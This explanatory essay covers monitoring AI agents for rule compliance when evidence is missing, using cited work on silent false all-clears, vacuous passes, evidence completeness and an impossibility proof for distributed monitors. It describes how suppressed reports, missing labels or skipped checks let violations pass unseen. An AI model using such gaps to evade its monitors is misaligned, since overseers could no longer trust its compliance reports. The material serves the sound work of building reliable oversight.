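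They also keep the unknowns on record when a violation decides the outcome. In their example, the original plate reaches 43.2 °C at normal flow, above the 40 °C limit, so it fails. Suppose nobody has simulated the higher flow rate that the task also covers. If the record contained only the failure, engineers might fix the temperature at normal flow and assume the plate now passes. Similarly, if the office agent's fifty-first email of the day is missing its labels, it violates R2, but a manager who excuses the extra email should still see that nobody has checked R3.

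Under XACML's "deny-overrides" method, the effect of an unknown result depends on what it could have been. One Deny decides the outcome, and an Indeterminate result that might have been a Deny prevents a Permit. If a policy that couldn't be evaluated could only have permitted the request, its failure doesn't matter once another policy has permitted it. The same reasoning applies whenever one approval is enough. If either Ana or Ben can approve an email and Ana has, the approval requirement is met even if Ben's decision is missing.

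The rule needs to cover a model judge's answer separately. FinVerify treats a failure reported by a learned model as a reason to abstain, so the model can prevent acceptance but can't establish a violation. If the company did this for R4, a flag from its judge would leave the email undetermined but could still send it to a reader.

Because R4 is required and nearly always undetermined, nearly every email would be undetermined overall, and the single verdict would stop being useful. If the company removed R4 from the list, emails could be reported as "cleared", but the report would omit a required rule. The company can instead name the constraints that a combined verdict covers, for example "R1 to R3 cleared, R4 undetermined".

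A separate rule determines how responses combine. In VeriWeave Govern, "deny" takes precedence over "review", and "review" over "allow". A policy can require review of a high-impact action even when the evidence is complete, so "review" doesn't necessarily mean that evidence was missing. Mushkani and colleagues likewise compute the need for human review separately from the result. If the program finds a violation but confidence in one of the facts is low, the result remains "does not meet" and the case also goes to an expert.

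Some channels can carry only two values. A program that checks a file before release typically returns an exit code, and zero lets the release go ahead. The audit tool in *Bounded Loops* returns a non-zero code both when a check fails and when it can't complete a check, and it reports the reason separately. The release stops in both cases, and the person who investigates can see whether the check failed or couldn't be completed.

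### When an unchecked email should wait

Since "undetermined" doesn't fix the response, the company needs another way to choose one. It can compare expected costs. Let p be the probability that an unchecked email breaks R3, H the harm if such an email goes out, and D the cost of delaying an email that was fine. Sending costs pH on average. Holding costs (1 − p)D, provided that the hold catches the breach and that delaying a bad email costs nothing. Holding is cheaper when

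pH > (1 − p)D, which is the same as p > D / (D + H).

With H = 100 and D = 2, the threshold is 2/102, or about 2%. If 5% of emails without labels break R3, the expected loss is 5 from sending one and 1.9 from holding it, so the company should hold it. The email is still 95% likely to be harmless, so the company should not record the hold as a finding of violation.

Holding and blocking have different thresholds. If blocking loses a legitimate email for good, at a cost of 20, the threshold for blocking rises to 20/120, or about 17%. At 5%, the company should hold the email, but if it can't, it should send the email rather than block it. A system that can only allow or block would therefore incur a higher cost.

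Emails with the same verdict on R4 can call for different responses. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 emails (1%) were misleading. With the same costs, that is below the 2% threshold, so the company sends an email when there is no evidence either way. About 7% of the emails flagged by the model judge were misleading, which is above the threshold, so the company should hold those for a reader. R4 remains undetermined for both groups until someone reads the emails.

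The formula resembles Besanson's threshold for an agent that has an incentive to take a forbidden risk, but here the company makes the comparison, and only because the check lacks evidence. If the law forbids a disclosure outright, the company may decide to hold every unchecked email regardless of the threshold.

The costs are estimates, and D can change during the day. If the company holds many emails for the same two reviewers, the queue grows and each delay costs more. At some point it may be better to release the less dangerous emails, or to stop the agent from writing more until the labels return.

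The value of p needs more care, because it has to be the rate among emails *without labels*. Suppose that only 1% of all emails break R3, which would suggest sending. But suppose also that labels go missing from 10% of compliant emails and 60% of violating ones, because the software often loses them when it converts files from the restricted archive. Among emails without labels, the proportion that break the rule is then

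(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 5.7%,

which is well above the threshold. The rate can also rise in response to the company's own policy. If emails without labels always go out, an attacker who controls what the agent reads has a reason to make the labels disappear.

The company can estimate p by having someone trace the data in a random sample of unlabeled emails. It can sample emails it has already sent, but if it samples held emails instead, any breaches it finds won't have reached a customer.

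## Why finding no violation is weaker than showing compliance

If an email has no origin labels, the monitor can't determine whether it breaks R3, the rule against unredacted data from restricted records. As with the earlier log that had a missing entry, some of the runs that fit the evidence comply and others don't. A single compliant run is enough to keep the monitor from showing a violation, but this doesn't establish compliance, which requires ruling out every violating run.

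The practical difference between finding no violation and showing compliance depends on how common violations are, how often the check runs, and how many violations it catches.

### What a completed check adds

Suppose 5% of an office's emails break R3. The check needs labels, which arrive for a random 60% of emails, so its coverage is 60%. When it runs, it catches 90% of the breaches and never flags a compliant email. Of 10,000 emails, 500 break the rule. The check runs on 300 of those and flags 270, which leaves 9,730 emails without a finding.

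| Emails without a finding | Breaches | Compliant | Share that break R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked, nothing found | 30 | 5,700 | 0.5% |
| Not checked | 200 | 3,800 | 5% |
| Both together | 230 | 9,500 | 2.4% |

A completed check that finds nothing therefore cuts the risk of a violation by a factor of nearly ten, while a check that didn't run leaves it at 5%. If the log marks both groups "not violated", a reader can only assign each entry the average risk of 2.4%.

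The general formula takes three quantities: the share p of emails that break the rule, the coverage c, and the detection rate d, which is the share of breaches that the check catches when it runs. A breach leaves no finding if the check doesn't run, with probability 1 − c, or if it runs and misses, with probability c(1 − d). These add up to 1 − cd. A compliant email never produces a finding, because the check raises no false alarms. By Bayes' rule,

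P(breach | no finding) = p(1 − cd) / (p(1 − cd) + (1 − p)) = p(1 − cd) / (1 − pcd).

With c = 1 this gives 0.005/0.955, or about 0.5%. With c = 0 it gives p, and with c = 0.6 it gives 0.023/0.973, or about 2.4%.

Coverage and detection rate enter the formula only as a product. A perfect check that runs on 60% of the emails leaves a risk of 2.1%, only slightly lower than the 2.4% left by the imperfect check at the same coverage. Running the imperfect check on every email would reduce the risk to 0.5%, so this office should spend its money on getting the labels to the monitor.

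The 2.4% is also misleading for deciding which emails to hold, because it is not the rate for either group. It is just above the threshold of about 2% at which holding an email was cheaper than sending it, so a company with only the merged record would hold all 9,730 emails, including the 5,730 that the check had already examined.

If the detection rate is zero, the formula again gives p, even at full coverage. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) calls it a "vacuous pass" when a verifier accepts something without examining what it was supposed to. The paper argues that a report of nothing bad means something only if someone has separately established that the detector can fire.

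Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, found a detector that apparently could not detect the failure it was meant to catch, which was a blank screen in the interactive artifacts that a deployed agent builds on request. The detector sampled a sparse grid of points and reported a blank screen only if all of them had nearly the same colour. People labelled 239 screenshots, 90 of them as blank, and the detector fired on none. Xu puts its detection rate at no more than 3.3%, with 95% confidence. Even at that upper limit, a clean result would lower a 5% risk of a blank screen only to 4.8%.

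### Evidence that is not missing at random

The calculation assumed that labels go missing equally often from compliant and violating emails. The earlier example of files converted from the restricted archive broke that assumption, and the same reasoning gives a general formula. Let m₁ be the probability that the evidence is missing from a violating run and m₀ the probability that it is missing from a compliant one. Then

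P(breach | evidence missing) = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

With p = 5%, m₁ = 80% and m₀ = 30%, this is 0.04/0.325, or about 12%, so an email without labels is more than twice as likely to break R3 as the average email. Missing labels raise the risk when m₁ is greater than m₀, leave it at 5% when the two are equal, and lower it when m₁ is less than m₀. The last case could happen if the company logged its restricted archive more carefully than everything else.

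Among 10,000 emails, the labels would be missing from 400 of the 500 breaches and from 2,850 of the 9,500 compliant emails. Coverage rises to 67.5%, so a company that reported only its coverage would appear to have improved. But the check now runs on only 100 of the breaches and detects 90. The other 410 are among the 9,910 emails without a finding, so an email with a merged entry of "not violated" has a 4.1% chance of being a breach, compared with 2.4% at the lower coverage.

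Xu measured the same effect in the agent that builds artifacts. Some of its checks load the finished build in a browser and probe it. When a build seemed unsafe to probe, the software skipped those checks and recorded each one as a pass. Over four samples, it skipped the checks on 144 of 895 broken builds and 1 of 972 acceptable ones.

The pipeline recorded skipped builds as passes, although 144 of the 145 were broken. About half the builds in the samples were broken, which is far more than most companies would expect in production. But even if only 5% were broken, the same skip rates would make a skipped build about 89% likely to be broken. That figure is rough because it depends on the single acceptable build that the software skipped, but a skip was still a strong sign that a build was broken.

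The skips also limit how much a better check could help. If the software withholds 16% of broken builds, a check that needs a running build can catch at most about 84% of them. One browser check ran on every build because it watched for script errors while the page loaded. It was also the only browser check whose alarms clearly distinguished broken builds from acceptable ones after Xu corrected for the number of checks tested.

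Xu's labels are imperfect. A build counted as broken if a model judge rejected it or a user complained, and as acceptable if it passed the judge, went live and drew no complaint. All four samples come from one deployment over a short period, and they may share builds, so the combined counts may include duplicates. But the pattern appeared in each sample, with 15.6% to 16.6% of broken builds skipped and at most 0.3% of acceptable ones.

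The likely reason is that whatever breaks a build also makes it hard to probe. Agents that send email can have the same problem, because a crash halfway through a task may both leave a customer with half an answer and stop the agent's software from writing the log.

### What zero violations in 300 emails proves

Companies usually report on many actions at once, for example that the monitor found no violations in 300 emails. If each email breaks the rule independently with probability q, and the check never misses a breach, the chance of finding none in n checks is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

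(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If n checks find no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. This is called the *rule of three*. With no violations in 300 checked emails, for example, the limit is about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication, and gives it for more than 30 cases.

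The n in the formula must be the number of emails the monitor evaluated. If it evaluated only 60 of the 300, chosen at random, the limit is about 5%. "No violations in 300 emails" would be true whether the monitor evaluated all 300 or only those 60, but in the second case a reader who used n = 300 would get a limit five times too low.

If the 60 weren't a random sample, the limit applies only to emails like those 60. If the other 240 went unchecked because their labels were missing, the check alone can't rule out that all 240 broke R3. *Missing data as data* gives a similar example about burglaries. If 99% of a city's population reports on burglaries and none of them reports one, burglary is probably rare there, but the same result from only 10% of the population is much weaker evidence.

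Missed breaches also raise the upper limit on the breach rate. If the check catches 90% of breaches, the rule of three limits only the rate of breaches it can catch. Dividing that limit by 0.9 gives the limit for all breaches, which is 1.1% for 300 emails and 5.6% for 60. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm when a study reports none, and how many patients they followed for how long.

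The emails must also be independent of each other. Three hundred copies of one template with different names are closer to one test than to 300. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) raises this problem about zero and near-zero results published by AI developers. One of those results came from repeated attempts at a single task, which the paper doesn't accept as a direct substitute for independent trials. It also notes that "0%" without a denominator or a rounding rule may not mean zero events. One violation in 300 emails is 0.3%, which a dashboard may well round to 0%.

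People can also read too much into the upper limit. It means that if the true rate were 1%, a clean run of 300 would happen only about one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the rate is 1%, or that the rate has a 95% probability of being lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit to be conservative can backfire in later calculations.

After 60 clean checks, for instance, the upper limit is 5%. An analyst who began by treating every possible rate as equally likely would expect a rate of 1/62, or about 1.6%. With the 2% threshold for holding emails, using the upper limit would mean holding them, while using the expected rate would mean sending them. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption meant to be neutral, gives an expected rate of about 0.8%. The paper recommends that analysts state and use what they already know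 about the rate, because supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting advice. In the office, that information could come from earlier samples that people traced by hand.

A few hundred clean checks are very weak evidence that an agent never commits a rare violation. If an agent leaks restricted data in one email in 10,000, a sample of 300 emails will contain no leak about 97% of the time. An agent that never leaks would produce a clean sample every time, so a clean sample hardly distinguishes the two agents. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 clean checks to show with 95% confidence that the leak rate is at most one in 10,000.

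*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states this as a theorem about safety tests of AI models. For any scoring rule and any maximum number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which a result of zero harms can't be informative evidence of safety at the chosen standard. Using more varied prompts doesn't help, but a stricter scoring rule might, because counting borderline cases as harms raises the measured rate. For R3, the company could count every email that draws on a restricted record and comes close to breaking the rule, since near misses are presumably more common than leaks. This would measure the rate of near misses, but the company would still have to judge how many of them turn into leaks.

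### A release gate that passed without checking

*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a program that counted violations without counting checks. The program was a release gate, which decided whether a new version of some software could be released. This software searched stored sensor readings for certain conditions. The gate had two false-alarm checks, to test whether the detector stayed silent when it should, and eight consistency checks. On one recorded run, the gate passed the release after 48 seconds, although it had run neither of the false-alarm checks and only six of the consistency checks.

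The checks read from several databases, one of which wasn't ready. The setup step caught the error, reduced it to a warning and continued. Every check that needed the database then failed to run, and the gate correctly marked those checks "unavailable". But it dropped them from the list before deciding.

It then applied two decision rules to what remained. For false alarms, it counted the failures among the checks that had produced a result and passed the release if there were none. No check had produced a result, so there were no failures and this part passed. For consistency, it joined the results with a logical "and" and rejected the release only if the outcome was False. The six passes gave True, and the two missing checks had no effect. If no check had run at all, the outcome would have been a "no answer" marker, which isn't equal to False, so the release would still have passed.

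| Results of the checks | Counting failures | Joining with "and", then testing for False | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ran and passed | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Some did not run, the rest passed | Pass | Pass | Fail: unable to determine |
| None ran | Pass | Pass | Fail: unable to determine |
| At least one ran and failed | Fail | Fail | Fail: violation |

Every step handled the error in a way its programmer could have defended, but nothing compared the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run. The only outward sign of trouble was the short running time, which most people would welcome.

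This went on for about two weeks. In the earlier formula, the false-alarm part had a coverage of zero, so no number of its passes would have changed the risk. A manager who saw two weeks of green builds might still reasonably have grown more confident.

Jeon's repair introduced a third value, "unable to determine", and made the gate fail on it. The repaired gate also compares the number of completed checks with an expected number, and prints both for each part. It calculates the expected number from the check definitions, so adding a check raises it. For consistency, the gate now fails on any result other than True, so "no answer" no longer passes. These stricter rules switch on automatically when the gate is used for a release decision, but stay off on programmers' own machines, where a database is often unavailable for harmless reasons.

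On the next run, the gate failed with six of eight checks, the same count it had previously passed. It passed again only after the team fixed the missing data and the counts reached eight of eight and seven of seven. Jeon also wrote 11 tests for the new decision rule. Six failed on the old code because it treated a run with no results as a pass. Jeon concluded that anyone who builds a gate should test it with an input on which every check fails to run, since inputs on which the checks succeed will never expose this fault.

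After the repair, the gate made sure that the checks ran, but it still didn't require each detector to find what it was supposed to find. It printed whether each one had, but didn't act on the result. Separate work later found a detector firing by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points. If it had stopped firing, the gate would still have passed the release. In the formula's terms, the repair raised the coverage c but not the detection rate d. A stricter threshold wouldn't have been enough, because some specifications are supposed to detect nothing, and the gate would first have to distinguish them from failed detectors.

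*Silent Success* is one person's account of a system that readers can't inspect. Jeon removed the names of the company's processes, tables and programs, and readers can check the paper's measurements only against a copy of the data that Jeon made. They therefore have to take the two weeks and the counts on trust. But anyone can confirm the logic that an empty list contains no failures, and Xu found skipped checks recorded as passes in an unrelated system. The paper establishes the fault only for the two rules that decided this run, not for the whole gate.

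Knowing that a checker can report a pass without checking anything doesn't seem to prevent the fault. While preparing the paper, Jeon used a program that searched files for confidential names. It reported a pass when it had skipped the only file it was given. Jeon had read the code several times without noticing the problem, and found it only by running the program.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

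Auditors use different words for the two strengths of conclusion. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is a standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. An auditor might use it to report on whether a company complied with a law. It has two levels of assurance.

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
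|---|---|---|
| Risk of missing a material error | Acceptably low | Acceptable, but higher |
| Amount of work | Enough for a positive opinion | Less, but enough to be meaningful |
| Form of the conclusion | "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law" | "Nothing has come to our attention" that suggests otherwise |

Reasonable assurance is weaker than proof because auditors test samples and rely on evidence that is often persuasive rather than conclusive. According to the standard, they can very rarely reduce the risk of error to zero. The standard also treats the level of assurance as a matter of professional judgment that ordinarily can't be quantified, so the 0.5% risk after a completed R3 check doesn't correspond to either level.

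The wording for limited assurance resembles "no violation found", but an auditor can use it only after doing enough work to raise the reader's confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount. The report must summarise that work and state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance would have been. The summary is normally more detailed than in a reasonable-assurance report, because a reader can't interpret "nothing has come to our attention" without knowing what the auditor examined.

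An auditor who can't get the necessary evidence can't use that wording as a substitute. Suppose an auditor plans to examine R3 on all 38 emails from one day, but six have no labels. The auditor can first try another method, such as tracing the data by hand, and if that works there is no limitation to report. If nothing works and the six emails could matter, the auditor must qualify the conclusion with an "except for", decline to give one, or withdraw from the job where the law allows it. The IAASB notes that this can happen even when the auditor has noticed nothing wrong. The non-violation default, by contrast, produces a favourable entry when the same evidence is missing.

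A planned limit on the work is different from evidence that unexpectedly fails to arrive. R4, the rule against misleading emails, has no predicate, but someone at the company reads one email in twenty. If that person picks the emails at random and finds nothing misleading, the company could use the limited form and report that "we read 50 of 1,000 emails, and none appeared misleading". This wouldn't be assurance under the standard, which requires an independent practitioner, and by the rule of three, up to about 6% of the emails could still be misleading. But readers could calculate that limit from the company's statement, which they couldn't do from 1,000 entries of "not violated".

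*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tests "skills", packages of instructions and code that people add to an agent, before anyone installs them. It runs the same task with and without the skill, in an environment that contains decoys such as fake credentials, and looks for harmful effects that the skill caused. The result is "no verified violation" only if every required test was completed without such an effect. If a required test couldn't reach the behaviour it was meant to check, the result is "unresolved". SkillSentry doesn't label a skill safe even after a full set of tests, because the skill can still misbehave under a condition that no test created.

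## What a monitor needs before it may report compliance

Unlike SkillSentry, which runs its own tests, a monitor for the office agent depends on reports from other programs. Before it reports compliance with a rule, it must therefore establish *evidence completeness*, meaning that every event relevant to the verdict has reached it.

### Gaps in what the monitor has received

LTL3, the three-valued logic for unfinished runs, leaves a verdict open when future events could change it, but it assumes that the monitor has received every past event. *Failure-aware Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zalinescu, 2015) covers systems whose networks can delay or lose reports. Its third truth value represents a gap in the monitor's knowledge.

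*Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) includes a policy under which a customer who makes a transaction of more than $2,000 may make no other for three days. Suppose the monitor receives reports that Alice made a $2,500 transaction on Monday and another on Wednesday, but Tuesday's reports have not arrived. The monitor can report a violation at once, because nothing that happened on Tuesday could change that result. If it had received only Monday's report, it could not report compliance until it had accounted for all of Alice's transactions over the following three days.

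The monitor starts with a single gap that covers all of time. Each event report splits a gap at the time of the event, and the monitor deletes a gap once it has established that no event happened in it. Basin and colleagues prove that filling a gap never overturns an earlier verdict of true or false.

In *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, Han (2026) proves the converse for systems in which several agents share information. Removing records can turn a definite finding into "unknown" but never into its opposite. Both results require that the monitor never treat a missing record as proof that nothing happened. Otherwise, it would report a breach of R1, the approval rule, whenever an approval report was late, and have to withdraw the finding when the report arrived.

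Logs can also contradict each other, for example if one system records that a manager approved a draft and another records that she refused it. Han checks for contradictions before reaching a verdict. If it finds any, the result is "measurement invalid", which means the records are faulty, whether or not the agents complied.

### Two runs that the monitor cannot tell apart

These methods evaluate whatever evidence has arrived. Kekatos and colleagues, in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, ask what has to arrive before a definite verdict is justified. In their model, several computers, called nodes, report events to one monitor. An adversary can delay or drop any message and can cut a node off entirely, but cannot forge or alter a report. Every event that the monitor receives therefore really happened. (A node that falsifies its own records is outside the model.)

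They define a *silent false all-clear* as a report of no violation, marked as resting on complete evidence, when the full trace contains a violation. They consider it worse than an ordinary missed detection, because the person who reads it cannot distinguish it from a correct report on a clean system. They then define three properties of a monitor:

- It is *sound* if it never gives a silent false all-clear and never reports a violation when the full trace has none.
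- It is *decisive* if it never answers "undetermined".
- It is *available* if it answers by every deadline.

No monitor in this model can have all three properties if proving a violation requires events from at least two nodes. For example, suppose the office agent sends its email through two servers, North and South, and the monitor must give a verdict at midnight on R2, the limit of 50 outside emails a day.

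| | North sends | South sends | Reports the monitor holds | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 30 | 21, but the adversary suppresses the last report | 50 | Violated |
| Run B | 30 | 20 | 50 | Cleared |

The monitor has received the same 50 reports in both runs, so it must give the same answer in both. Answering "cleared" would be a silent false all-clear in run A, and answering "violated" would be a false accusation in run B. The monitor can avoid both errors by answering "undetermined", which means it is not decisive, or by waiting past midnight, which means it is not available.

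The general proof replaces the 51 emails with any smallest set of events that proves a violation. In one run, all of these events happen and the adversary suppresses the report of one. In the other run, that event never happens, and the remaining events do not prove a violation because the set was the smallest possible. The monitor again receives the same evidence in both runs.

The proof depends on three assumptions:

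- The evidence comes from at least two nodes. If South sent all the email, a monitor on South could count it without waiting for any report.
- Messages can take any length of time. If every message that a server sent arrived within a minute, a longer silence would be informative.
- The monitor has a deadline. Without one, it could wait instead of guessing.

Under these conditions, a sound monitor that meets its deadlines must be able to report "undetermined". If a company's dashboard allows only two values, its monitor therefore cannot be both sound and on time for rules like R2.

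### Accounting for every event

A monitor that always answered "undetermined" would be sound and available. Kekatos and colleagues exclude such a monitor by adding a fourth requirement. Whenever no event is missing, the monitor must reach the correct verdict within a bounded delay. To meet this requirement, a monitor must be able to detect whether any events are missing.

The monitor can detect most losses if each server numbers its own events. A gap in the numbers, like the missing second entry in the earlier log, proves that the monitor lacks an event, although that event may still be on its way. This test misses the loss in run A because the adversary suppressed South's last report, and the remaining numbers, 1 to 20, have no gap.

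A regular status message covers that case by giving the time and the highest number each server has used. At midnight in run A, South's message contains 21, so the monitor can detect that one report is missing. In run B, the message contains 20, and the monitor can clear R2.

The adversary can suppress status messages too. If South's midnight message arrives in neither run, the two runs look alike again and the monitor has to report "undetermined". The theorem therefore still holds, but status messages let the monitor give a definite verdict whenever they arrive.

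To detect that a status message is absent, the monitor needs a timeout, and choosing one requires an assumption about how slow the network can be. If the timeout is too short, the monitor will treat messages that are merely late as absent, leaving some verdicts undetermined. The timer also has to run on the monitor's own clock, because a monitor that checked only when a message arrived would do nothing if every server were cut off.

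Kekatos and colleagues attach a completeness value to each verdict.

| State of a server's reports | How the monitor detects it | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| All accounted for | Numbers match the status message | Intact |
| Received in a conflicting order | Comparison of event times with the order of receipt | Degraded |
| One or more missing | Gap, or a status message with a higher number | Incomplete |
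| No word from the server | Timeout | Unavailable |

A verdict that draws on several servers takes the lowest of their values. If that value is not "intact", the *downgrade rule* changes "no violation" to "undetermined". It does not change "violated", because the events that prove a violation did happen. In the same cases, the non-violation default would change "undetermined" to "no violation".

After a server stops sending messages, its reports still look intact until the timeout expires. Kekatos and colleagues therefore date each verdict to the *evidence frontier*, the latest time up to which every server has accounted for its events. If North's last status message covers the period to 23:50 and South's covers it to 23:40, the monitor can clear R2 only up to 23:40. If South then stops sending messages, the frontier stays at 23:40, and the verdict remains correct for that period but becomes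 less informative about the present as time passes.

### What it takes to clear a rule and to prove a breach

If South sends no message to the monitor for an hour, the monitor cannot tell whether South sent ten emails or none. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the monitor can definitively report no violation only if it receives at least one message per reporting window from each node that could have evidence of a violation that no other node has. One message is enough for any number of events at a node, because a single number covers them all.

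To prove a violation, a monitor needs only reports of the events that constitute it. If the monitor has received 51 reports of outside emails, R2 is violated, even if both servers then fail and a hundred other reports are missing. One report of an offending email is enough to prove a violation of R3, the rule against unredacted restricted data.

R1 is different because a breach includes the absence of an approval. Kekatos and colleagues handle such absences by treating status messages as commitments. Suppose an email went out at 13:55, and the approval system's 14:00 message gives 212 as its latest approval number. If the monitor holds all 212 approvals and none covers that email, the email violated R1. For a single email, R1 reverses the usual pattern, because one surviving approval can clear the email but proving a breach takes a complete approval log. To report compliance with R1 for the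 whole day, the monitor also needs a complete list of that day's emails.

### Tests on a robot swarm

Kekatos and colleagues tested the protocol on monitors for a swarm of four surveillance robots whose missions are planned by a language model. They used an autopilot simulator and real message brokers (programs that pass messages between computers). One rule forbade the robots from collectively assembling a certain package of intelligence, another limited the swarm's total emissions, and a third required authorisation before entry to a sensitive zone. Each run had either no fault, one dropped report that was needed to prove a violation, or one jammed robot. Across the runs, the complete trace showed a violation in nine incidents.

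| Arrangement | Silent false all-clears |
|---|---|
| A separate check on each robot | 9 |
| A central monitor that uses whatever arrives | 3 |
| The full protocol | 0 |
| The protocol without gap detection | 1, with the dropped report |
| The protocol without the monitor's own clock | 2, with the jammed robot |

The separate checks failed every time because no single robot held all the evidence of a violation. The central monitor received reports from all four robots but had no way to indicate that some were missing. Removing one mechanism at a time shows that the monitor needs the clock to detect a robot that has stopped sending, and gap detection in the report numbers to detect one lost report from a robot that is still sending.

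Nine incidents are too few to establish a low failure rate, so the main support for the protocol is its proof. Kekatos and colleagues computed the correct verdicts by running essentially the same rule code on the complete trace. The experiment therefore tests whether the evidence arrives, and would not reveal a badly written rule.

### Which nodes should have reported

A monitor can account for every event from North and South and still be wrong if the company has added a third mail server without notifying the monitor. If the company retires South without notifying it, the monitor will wait for status messages that never come. Kekatos and colleagues prove that, for thresholds and coverage rules, a sound monitor sometimes has to abstain unless nodes report their own arrivals and departures through the same protected channel as other evidence. Even a perfect reachability test doesn't help,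 because it can't distinguish a node that has left from one that an adversary has cut off.

The test used four robots, each assigned one sector to watch. In some missions, a robot left and no other robot took over its sector, which broke the rule. In others, a robot kept watching but an adversary silenced it. A monitor that treated lasting silence as a departure wrongly reported compliance 24 times without warning. A monitor that assumed the silent robot was still there made no such errors, but it left 27 verdicts undetermined when the departure had already settled them. When the monitor received departures as numbered reports, it decided all 24 scored cases correctly and still returned "undetermined" for the silenced robots.

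Larger systems often have collectors, which gather reports from nearby nodes and forward them. If a collector also numbers the reports, destroying it can remove both the reports and any sign that they existed. In one test, collectors numbered the reports, and robots deleted each report once a collector had confirmed it. When a collector was destroyed, the loss stayed hidden for the remaining 22 time steps of the mission. Having the robots number their own reports shortened this to 7 steps. Dating verdicts to the evidence frontier eliminated the false all-clears, but the verdicts lagged by 4.3 steps on average.

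The lost reports could be recovered only if the robots kept their copies until the monitor itself confirmed receipt. Each mail server in the office should therefore number its own events and not delete them just because a log collector has confirmed receipt.

### An evidence check for each rule

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar distinction to 359 recorded runs of retail customer-service agents. The paper is mainly about predicting an agent's failure before a run ends, but it also audits the runs against five rules. One rule allows a cancellation, return or exchange only if the order's status permits it. Another requires a refund to go to the original payment method or the owner's gift card.

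Each rule has two automata. For the order-status rule, the first checks the safety formula

G ((attempt ∧ known) → status_ok)

Whenever the agent attempts an operation and an earlier tool reply has established the order's status, that status must permit the operation. The second automaton checks the evidence formula

G (attempt → known)

which requires such a reply before every attempt. If the agent attempts a return without a record of the order's status, *known* is false, so the safety formula cannot fail on that attempt. Used alone, the safety automaton would thus apply the non-violation default. The evidence automaton keeps the two cases apart.

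| Safety automaton | Evidence automaton | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Any result | Violated |
| No violation | Evidence present for every attempt | Satisfied |
| No violation | Evidence missing for at least one attempt | Unknown |

The benchmark had scored 265 of the runs as successes and 94 as failures. The published counts imply the following totals across the five rules.

| Result for the whole run | Successes | Failures |
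|---|---|---|
| At least one violation | 21 | 19 |
| No violation, but at least one unknown | 6 | 0 |
| All rules satisfied | 238 | 75 |

With the safety automata alone, 319 runs would have appeared compliant instead of 313. The difference is small because the retail tools usually return the facts needed to check the rules. All 12 unknown verdicts concerned one rule, that a replacement item must be an available variant of the same product, and six of those runs had also violated another rule. The 313 include runs that satisfied a rule only because they never attempted the operation it governs.

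A successful outcome was weak evidence of compliance. In five of the 21 successful runs with violations, the store's software never rejected the forbidden call. Han found a similar pattern in teams of agents that had to weigh reports under set rules, including one that copies of the same story count only once. When Han broke the rules for accepting or weighing reports, the team still reached the right answer in 43 of 72 runs.

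Huang and colleagues audited the 359 runs retrospectively, using rules they derived from failures among those same runs, so the results don't predict violation rates elsewhere. They compared the automata with a separate implementation on 1,575 decisions about individual calls and found no mismatches. This suggests that the code is right, but not that the five rules capture the store's policy.

The evidence automaton checks only that a relevant tool reply appears earlier in the trace, not that every event arrived. If the log had lost a later reply that changed the order's status, *known* would still be true and the safety automaton would use the old status. A company would need numbered events to detect the missing reply.

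Asking a language model whether the evidence is sufficient is less dependable. Han found that a model with a generic prompt often gave answers more certain than the records supported. Prompts that stated which records could establish a violation largely prevented this on the same records. When Han removed irrelevant records, the model's conclusion under such a prompt never changed on the benchmark, which supplied 287 valid pairs. On an independently developed system, it stayed the same for only 13 pairs out of 28. For that system, the model still returned "unknown" whenever Han deleted the decisive record.

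### The price in messages and undetermined verdicts

Kekatos and colleagues measured the overhead of completeness by varying what each robot sent. In the table, "summary" means the status message, and the last two columns count verdicts at successive time steps.

| Each robot sends | Bytes per robot per window | Detects the violation | Silent false all-clears | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
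| All events and a summary | 364 | Yes | 0 of 69 | 26 of 69 |
| Half the events and a summary | 192 | No | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| A summary only | 24 | No | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| All events, no summary | 340 | Yes | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Nothing | 0 | No | 36 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

Leaving out the summary reduced traffic by less than 7% and led to 25 silent false all-clears. Because the summary's size is constant, its share of traffic falls as systems get busier, from 19% at one event per window to under 2% at sixteen. These figures use nominal message sizes, but the comparison depends mainly on the summary being small and constant in size. The median time to a verdict over the live brokers was 3.7 milliseconds.

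Kushwaha and colleagues note that engineers sometimes drop events on purpose to reduce the monitor's workload. But a monitor that receives only half the events cannot report compliance with a rule when the summary shows that the other half exists. In the swarm test, the monitor could not prove the violation either, because the missing half included part of the forbidden package.

Undetermined verdicts are the larger drawback. Even with full reporting, the monitor abstained at 26 of 69 time steps (38%). Normal operation should produce fewer abstentions, since two of the three runs had deliberate faults. The monitor that never abstained gave a false all-clear at about a third of its time steps, so always giving a verdict had little value.

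If the monitor abstains when reports are missing, an attacker who suppresses South's reports can no longer obtain a false clearance of R2, but can keep the verdict undetermined for as long as the interference lasts. If the company holds email while the verdict is undetermined, the attacker can stop its email. If the company lets email through, the limit has no effect during the attack.

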